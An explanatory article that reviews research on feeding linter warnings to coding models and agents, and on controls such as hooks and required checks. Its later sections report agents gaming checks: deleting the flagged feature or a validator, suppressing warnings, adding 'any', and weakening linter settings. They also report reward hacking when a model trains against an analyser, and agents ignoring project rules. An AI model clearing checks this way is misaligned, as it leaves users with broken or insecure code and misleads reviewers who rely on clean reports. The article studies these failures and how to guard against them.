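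The damage can be hard to spot. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that an attack broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, because attackers couldn't reach the servers either. Anyone who measured only security would count this as progress. The application would also work on the developer's own machine, so they might discover the problem only after installing it elsewhere.

When a warning flags something the task asks for, models don't always remove it. Another Semgrep rule flags programs that fetch a web address supplied while the program is running, which many RiskyPy tasks ask for. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of these cases, possibly because fetching the address is the whole purpose of such a task, whereas the network setting is one detail in a long specification.

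Lunghi and colleagues suggest filtering out warnings that conflict with the task before the model gets them, since telling it to ignore them isn't enough. They also suggest letting the model contest a warning, so that it must either fix the code or explain why the task needs the flagged behaviour. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a similar system, which first judges whether a warning is a false alarm, then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning. In one of its examples, an analyser reported an unused field, but deleting the field as the rule's documentation advised would have broken the program. A later version of the analyser made an exception for such cases.

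A model that has to judge each warning faces the same difficulties that language models had with PMD's false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which coding agents filtered out most of a security analyser's false alarms but risked suppressing real vulnerabilities too. A team that always uses containers could switch off the rule about the network address.

### Which fixes the models could make

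Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted the models, and four of them account for most of the cases in which a fix was possible:

- **XML parser.** Python's standard tool for reading XML files is vulnerable to maliciously written files. A library called defusedxml offers safer versions of the same functions, so the model can often just swap one for the other.
- **`eval`.** This function runs a piece of text as Python code. A calculator might use it to work out a formula that the user types, but an attacker could type a harmful command instead. To get rid of `eval`, the model has to write its own code for reading formulas.
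- **`pickle`.** This is a way of saving Python data to a file, and loading a malicious file can run an attacker's code. Replacing it means choosing another format and changing both the code that saves the data and the code that loads it.
- **Shell commands.** A program can hand the operating system a command as one piece of text, and an attacker who controls part of the text may be able to add a second command. The safer way is to pass the command as a list of separate parts, but features such as sending one command's output to another then need extra code.

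The table shows how many cases Steering solved and how many it broke, out of all cases where the rule interrupted the model. A case counts as solved if an insecure program became secure and still worked.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML parser | 30 solved, 2 broken (of 99) | 9 solved, 6 broken (of 99) | 0 solved, 2 broken (of 33) |
| `eval` | 21 solved, 0 broken (of 33) | 2 solved, 23 broken (of 63) | 0 solved, 6 broken (of 19) |
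| `pickle` | 7 solved, 2 broken (of 12) | 3 solved, 6 broken (of 14) | 1 solved, 4 broken (of 6) |
| Shell commands | 4 solved, 5 broken (of 45) | 1 solved, 3 broken (of 48) | 0 solved, 5 broken (of 18) |

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that rules with a local fix benefit most. This makes sense because swapping one library for another leaves the rest of the program unchanged, while a larger change gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The two Qwen models broke about 6% of programs when they had to replace the XML parser, but about a third when they had to remove `eval`. They could delete the dangerous call but often couldn't write a working replacement.

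However, the pattern doesn't hold for DeepSeek, which did best on `eval`. The evidence for local fixes also comes from only one rule, and with nine cases solved and six broken, the benefit for Qwen2.5-72B is unclear. A safer conclusion is that weaker models should get only warnings with very simple fixes. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen model has five times as many parameters as the smaller one and had much the same trouble. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from another company, so we can't tell from the study what made it better.

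The counts of broken programs are probably too low. The researchers recorded Steering as having no effect whenever the original program was already secure, even if the new version no longer worked. For the network address rule, they list 38 broken programs, although the models removed the address from 79 programs that had worked.

### Passing the linter without being secure

These methods look much better when researchers measure success by the absence of warnings than when they measure it by security. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no warnings from 10% to 57%, but raised the share that worked and were secure only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Lunghi and colleagues compared the two measures for four linter-guided methods on each of the three models. All 12 results were significant improvements by the linters' count, but only two were by the judge's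 count.

Much of the difference comes from false alarms. Over half of DeepSeek's flagged programs were already secure, so clearing their warnings couldn't make them more secure. In another 9% to 12% of cases on RiskyPy, depending on the model, the warning went away and the program still worked but was insecure. Some of these programs may have had a second weakness that no rule covers. Others may have kept the same weakness in a form the rule doesn't match, as with the slightly more complex host name verifier that Android Lint missed.

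Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for weaknesses in code that linters had not flagged. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security collections, and 654 files got no warnings. A language model then searched those files for vulnerabilities and tried to exploit the ones it found. It fully or partly succeeded in 95 of the 654 files, about one in seven.

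That figure doesn't apply to ordinary code, because the collections consist of risky tasks and deliberately vulnerable programs. It could also be too high or too low. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, may have missed vulnerabilities, but it also wrote the attacks and decided whether they had worked, so it may have confirmed some that weren't real. Some of the weaknesses it confirmed most often were predictable random numbers and password protection that is too quick to compute. FixDroid had rules for similar mistakes, so a better set of rules could probably close part of the gap.

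The gap between satisfying an analyser and writing secure code can grow if a model trains against the analyser. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to write code, rewarding them for passing ordinary tests and a security check. When the check was a static analyser, the smaller model's reward kept rising, but the share of its programs that were both working and secure eventually began to fall. That share ended at 39% on new tasks, compared with 49% when the check was a set of attacks on the running program. Using both checks gave 57%, so the analyser was still useful when combined with the attacks.

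### Stronger models and larger projects

The models in the November study were well behind the best available at the time. Le and colleagues also tested feedback on GPT-5.4-mini, using 119 security-related tasks in five programming languages. The model had up to five rounds to improve each program, with one of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Apparent gain in security | Real gain in working, secure programs |
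|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the running program | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL warnings | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A language model's opinion of the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Security tests written by a language model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The apparent gain is measured with the same kind of feedback the model received, and the real gain with hidden tests. CodeQL's warnings helped, but the gain of 6.7 points amounts to only eight tasks. In a separate check, CodeQL caught about a third of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. It is also slower and more thorough than a linter, so these results don't show how much Semgrep or Bandit would help the same model.

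The attacks worked much better. In this system, FALCON, a language model writes short scripts that attack the program, and a separate checker examines what happens when they run. GPT-5.4-mini then gets the script, a record of what the program did and the reason it was unsafe. The developers who tried ASIDE had wanted much the same thing, an example of what an attacker could do. A successful attack also can't be a false alarm in the way a matched pattern can, although the checker still makes some mistakes.

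A model's opinion of the code didn't help here, but DeepSeek gained 11 points on RiskyPy by reviewing its own work. The models, tasks and instructions all differed, so it isn't clear why the results did too. Self-review may therefore not be a reliable substitute for a linter.

Almost all of these experiments used single files, and problems seem to be harder to fix in whole projects. Le and colleagues put FALCON inside three coding agents and gave them 186 tasks in existing Python projects. The share of tasks that passed the security tests rose by only three to five percentage points, including a rise from 20% to 25% for GPT-5.4. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that repeated repair worked best within one file. Across a project, the causes of problems were harder to locate, and later rounds of repair often fixed side effects of earlier ones.

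Newer models may at least break fewer programs when repairing code. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 in three languages and found that repeated repair rarely stopped a program from working. In nine of the 12 cases left unfixed, the model had changed the wrong part of the code. A linter's warning could help by naming a line, but only if the mistake is on that line.

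Lunghi and colleagues didn't test coding agents, but their approach would be easy to adapt to them. *YUL* (2026) explains that agents such as Claude Code let users set up hooks, commands that run automatically at fixed points in the agent's work. A hook could run a linter after every edit. The agent could then read the project's other files before deciding what to do about a warning, and test its fix afterwards. But an agent that tested its server from inside the same container might not notice the missing network address, because connections from there would still work.

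## When an agent clears the warning without fixing the code

An agent that can edit a whole project can delete the flagged code, add a comment that silences the linter, or change the linter's settings. The warning disappears in every case, so a clean report doesn't prove that anyone fixed the code.

### Planted defects in ten projects

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) examines how often agents repair code and how often they just remove it. Wynter prepared 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature, for ten open-source projects in five programming languages. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of the pull requests and left the other five correct.

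Twenty-two of the 25 broke a rule specific to the project. For example, a project may forbid code that handles data from importing code that handles web pages, or require a test for every new command. An agent may not be able to tell from the code that such a rule exists. The other three contained mistakes visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still calls by its old name.

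Three Claude models worked on the pull requests through Claude Code: Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 (the largest). Each model tried every pull request five times without a checker and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker set up with the projects' rules. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no replacement code.

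A run counted as a repair only if every planted defect was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker | Cost per change alone | Cost per change with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

Sonnet with the checker repaired twice as many runs as Fable without it, at about a fifth of the cost. These costs exclude licences, and someone also has to give the checker each project's rules.

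Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, which is a reason to treat the results with some caution. Wynter wrote the scoring rules before running any agents and published the outcome of every run. But outsiders can see the agents' changes only if they sign a confidentiality agreement, and the team that built the checker also built the scorer.

The two groups also had different instructions. Agents working alone had to review the pull request against the project's conventions and fix any problems, while agents with the checker had to fix its findings and got a second attempt if any remained. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the findings themselves.

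The checker's findings probably account for much of the improvement, because the gains came where agents lacked information. Without the checker, the models fixed the mistake in 44 of 45 runs where it was visible in the code. When the mistake broke a rule about the project's structure, they fixed it in only 37 of 135 runs without the checker, but in 121 of 135 with it.

### Deleting the feature

Suppose a pull request adds a file that imports something the project's rules forbid. To fix the code, an agent has to reorganise it so that it no longer needs the import. Deleting the file is easier and also removes the violation. Since the file is new, the rest of the project probably works without it.

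Working alone, Fable cleared the warning by removing the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, usually by deleting a file that the pull request had added. CodeAssure's deletion check reports when such a file is missing, and Wynter repeated the experiment with this check switched off. The table shows the outcomes before Wynter tested whether the repaired code compiled.

| Model | Setup | Repaired | Feature removed | Defect remained |
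|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Alone | 35 | 13 | 77 |
| | Checker without deletion check | 89 | 19 | 17 |
| | Full checker | 107 | 7 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Alone | 59 | 31 | 35 |
| | Checker without deletion check | 92 | 29 | 4 |
| | Full checker | 118 | 2 | 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | Alone | 56 | 44 | 25 |
| | Checker without deletion check | 108 | 17 | 0 |
| | Full checker | 125 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who counted only remaining defects would score removed features as successes. By that count, Fable alone would succeed in 100 of 125 runs (80%), compared with 72% for Sonnet, even though Sonnet repaired slightly more. The deletion check raised Sonnet's repairs from 92 to 118, but the researcher would miss this improvement because Sonnet cleared the defect in 121 runs without the check and 120 with it.

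A fix rate has the same weakness, because it counts deleting flagged code as changing it. Developers also deleted flagged code, including most of the leaking inner classes in Android apps, but usually because they no longer wanted it. In Wynter's experiment, the agent deleted the code that was the whole purpose of the pull request.

Larger models removed features more often when working alone, partly because Haiku failed to clear most of the defects. But even among runs in which the defect disappeared, Haiku had removed the feature in 27%, Sonnet in 34% and Fable in 44%. Wynter suggests that more capable agents may be more prone to take drastic steps, but didn't test this.

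Removing a feature can be reasonable if it doesn't belong in the project, but the agents had nobody to ask whether the feature mattered. In an earlier study by Wynter, agents with the same checker needed a person's approval to delete a file, and nobody was there to give it. Those agents repaired 91% to 100% of the changes. That study used different changes and an earlier version of Sonnet, so the approval step may not be the reason for the high rates.

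The deletion check also misses smaller deletions, because it looks only for missing or empty files. In two Python pull requests, agents cleared a defect a total of 21 times across all the setups by deleting a validator (code that checks incoming data) while leaving its file in place. This satisfied the rule about imports, but removing a validator can make a program less secure.

An agent may keep a feature but write code that doesn't compile. Nine of Fable's repairs with the full checker failed this way, all in one project. The agents had no compiler, and they would probably catch many such mistakes in ordinary use, when they would have one. After Wynter excluded repairs that failed to compile or lost the feature, the deletion check raised Fable's repair rate by 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It raised Haiku's by 15 points and Sonnet's by 21.

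### Unnecessary changes and missed defects

Without the checker, agents rarely left a correct pull request unchanged. Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable edited it in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. When the agents had the checker, it reported no problems in these pull requests, and they changed nothing.

The instructions may explain most of this difference. An agent told to fix a list of findings has nothing to do when the list is empty, while a request to fix "any problems" suggests that there are some. Wynter also had Haiku and Sonnet respond to comments from GitHub Copilot's automatic reviews. Both models edited correct code in 12 of 15 runs, and the comments didn't significantly improve their repair rates on the defective pull requests.

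An agent given a list of findings can miss problems that aren't on it. In one pull request, a change to a function broke four places that called it, but CodeAssure reported only one. Haiku fixed only that one in four of its five runs. Without CodeAssure's findings, it had repaired all four calls every time.

Pylint found all four. Wynter ran it and eight other free tools, including Semgrep, ESLint and PMD, on the pull requests without project-specific rules. Together they found eight of the 31 defects. Rust's compiler and linter, which Wynter counted as one tool, found six of the eight.

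CodeAssure found at least part of each of the 31 defects, but it had been given the projects' rules, including the kinds of rule that Wynter broke on purpose. Semgrep and some of the other tools also accept custom rules, and might have found many more defects if someone had written rules for these projects. The comparison is good evidence that a checker needs to know a project's rules, but it only weakly supports the claim that CodeAssure is a better analyser. It also provides little evidence about security smells, because most of the defects concerned how a project organises its code.

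### Why people suppress warnings

Suppressing a warning, unlike deleting the flagged code, leaves that code in place. For example, the comment `# pylint: disable=invalid-name` stops Pylint from reporting names that break its naming rules. Someone trying out the program would probably notice if a deletion had removed a feature, but they would see no change from a suppressed security warning.

Human developers often suppress warnings. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects, or about one for every six files. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200. Only 39 of the 7,357 were for security warnings.

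The researchers looked for explanations in commits and asked developers why they had suppressed warnings. Of the 206 suppressed Python warnings in this part of the study, 63 were false alarms. For another 100, developers agreed with the warning but chose not to act on it, usually because their project followed a different convention. These warnings came from only 33 commits, so a few large commits could have strongly affected the totals.

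*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), a study of Java projects, also found that a minority of suppressions were for false alarms. It concluded that many suppressions added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder.

Suppressions also go out of date. In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied more closely, 952 of 1,873 suppressions no longer hid any warning. Sometimes a developer had fixed the problem but left the comment behind. In 99 cases, Pylint had renamed the rule.

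Old suppressions can hide new problems. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that later hid additional warnings, probably without anyone intending it. One comment at the top of a file hid three warnings when the developer added it and later hid another 56. Pylint can report suppressions that no longer hide any warnings, but this option is off by default.

### Suppression by agents

The closest evidence on how often agents silence warnings comes from TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks what type of value each variable holds. Declaring a variable as `any` switches off most of these checks for that variable. This can serve the same purpose as suppressing a linter warning, though it isn't the same thing.

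*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests from agents with 269 from people, all involving changes to types. Agents added `any` nine times as often as people, an average of 2.16 times per pull request compared with 0.24. They also more often used other constructs that override the type checker.

The averages are per pull request, and agents may have submitted larger ones, so the gap may be smaller for equal amounts of code. The agents also differed. GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it, while Cursor added it about two and a half times for every removal. Lee and colleagues suspected that agents use these constructs to get past checks quickly, but the counts can't show why an agent added one.

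They also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of people's, and warn that type problems may be slipping through. These rates don't show that reviewers were easier on agents, because they include pull requests that were neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they were still undecided. Projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of people's, so among those with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of people's.

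Suppression can be the right choice for an agent, especially when a repair would change how the program behaves. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type information to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't fix a type error without changing the program's behaviour, it adds the comment `@ts-expect-error`. The agent marks real bugs for a person to review and explains why the other errors are harmless. TypeScript reports an error when such a comment is no longer needed, which prevents the build-up of useless suppressions that Hu and colleagues found.

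A suppression can also hide more than the warning it was meant for. *CodeCureAgent* suppresses warnings it classifies as false alarms, using either a comment or an annotation. The comment, `//NOSONAR`, hides every kind of warning on one line. An annotation can hide a single kind of warning, but it applies to a whole method or class and may hide future problems there. The system prefers the comment, which affects only one line but could still hide a security warning on it.

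A change to the linter's settings can have a much wider effect. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* describes an agent's pull request that failed because the project's linter didn't work with a newer version of the Go language. A later revision updated the linter, reduced the number of checks and let the build continue even if the linter failed. This was meant to be temporary, but until someone reversed it, a successful build no longer meant the code had passed the linter.

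Teams could treat new suppressions and weaker settings as findings, as CodeAssure does with deleted files. A reviewer could then see what an agent had silenced by reading only a few lines. Similarly, Microsoft's C++ analyser can now record suppressions and the reasons for them so that teams can audit them later (Microsoft, 2025).

### Rules in instruction files

A team could also tell its agents not to delete features or suppress warnings. Many projects have an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that agents read at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that the most common rule in these files for describing a pull request was to include a test plan or other evidence of verification.

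*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents complete tasks. Four agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the files the projects' developers had written. The success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the files, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and costs rose by up to 19%. Files the models wrote themselves raised costs by 20% or more on average and didn't improve the results.

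The files did change how agents worked. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python projects, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. The tests checked whether the finished code worked, so they could easily miss benefits such as following a project's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for unusual requirements that agents wouldn't otherwise know about.

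Whether agents follow an instruction seems to depend on its content. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined agents' commits in real projects and found that agents followed most of the measurable instructions more than half the time, but almost never followed some of them.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports a test of four agents on 106 issues from 49 open-source projects. Some projects require an extra step, such as disclosing the use of AI or verifying the work. Agents complied in 77% to 100% of cases when the rule was in a file they read, or after a reminder or a round of feedback. But no agent refused work that a project had banned AI from doing. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where it was explicitly told to withdraw it.

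Banning one shortcut may work better than asking an agent to give up a whole task, since agents are built to complete tasks. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that replaced missing software components with fakes to get a project running. Telling them not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it, and some agents broke the rule just after quoting it. The samples were small, but this is probably the closest parallel to telling an agent not to suppress warnings.

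An agent's instructions may not match the code. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which others. Existing code broke 33 of the rules when they were written, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. An agent that reads one of these broken rules and then copies the style of the surrounding code gets contradictory guidance.

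The same study found that 0.29% of commits made with visible help from agents broke these rules, compared with 0.16% of other commits. Only 14 violations occurred among 7,480 commits, so the difference may well be due to chance.

### Checks outside the agent

Some instructions to agents would work better as linter rules. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) identifies 58 cases of "lint leakage", in which a file contains style rules that a linter could enforce, such as a maximum line length. A linter applies such a rule every time, while a model may stop following it or give it less weight than the task.

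*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that splits an instruction file into individual rules and has a language model write a program to check each one. For a rule about running commands, the program intercepts the agent's commands. For a rule about code, it searches the syntax tree, and for a rule about imports, it follows the connections between files. If a rule is too vague for any of these methods, a language model judges whether the code complies, which brings back some of the uncertainty of relying on a model.

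Hooks can run such checks while an agent works, whether or not the model remembers the rule. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) says that Claude Code can run a hook before or after each action, such as editing a file or running a command. A hook that runs before an action can block it. *YUL* adds that when a hook blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message instead of the action's result, so it can correct the problem and try again.

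A hook can help even without blocking anything. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent already instructed to verify its work before submitting. Adding a hook that repeated this instruction when the agent was about to submit raised its score from 62.5 to 72.5. The gain fits the idea behind just-in-time feedback, but it was measured on the tasks used to develop the system, so it may be smaller elsewhere.

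A team could combine these controls in four steps:

1. After each edit, a hook runs a fast linter and passes any warnings to the model.
2. Before the agent commits its work, another hook checks for remaining warnings, deleted files and new suppressions. If it finds any, it blocks the commit.
3. When the agent opens a pull request, the project's server runs the linter again, along with slower security scans.
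4. The site hosting the project refuses to merge the pull request until the required checks pass.

The server has to repeat the linter's checks because a hook covers only agents that have it installed, and anyone who can edit an agent's settings can remove it. On GitHub, a project can choose which checks must pass before anyone merges a change into its main branch. Administrators can normally bypass this requirement, but the project can prevent that. An agent working under an administrator's account might also be able to bypass it, so it is safer to give agents their own accounts with fewer permissions.

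The agent also shouldn't be able to change the rules it has to pass. Wynter made the rule files read-only for this or a similar reason, and a project could require a person to approve any change to its linter settings.

A team also shouldn't rely on an agent's own report that it has fixed something. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that prepares AI-written web applications for release. The tool accepts a fix only if the check that raised the warning now passes, and it undoes any fix that makes another check fail. In a test on 23 sample projects, it rejected 25 of 237 fixes that had been reported as applied. Many of its rules require something to be present, such as a page that shows whether the application is running, and an agent can't satisfy those by deleting code. Rerunning the check isn't enough for a rule that forbids a pattern, because the check also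 passes if the agent deletes the whole feature.

Blocking every warning would also cause problems. Existing code may break the rule, as Ghimire and Damian found, so a new check could stop unrelated changes. To avoid this, the team can apply the check only to new violations or clean up the old ones first, as Google does before it introduces a build error. A false alarm is worse, because an agent that can't continue until the warning disappears has a strong incentive to overcomply, delete the feature or hide the warning. The agent therefore needs another option, such as proposing a suppression with a written reason and leaving the decision to someone who knows what the program should do.
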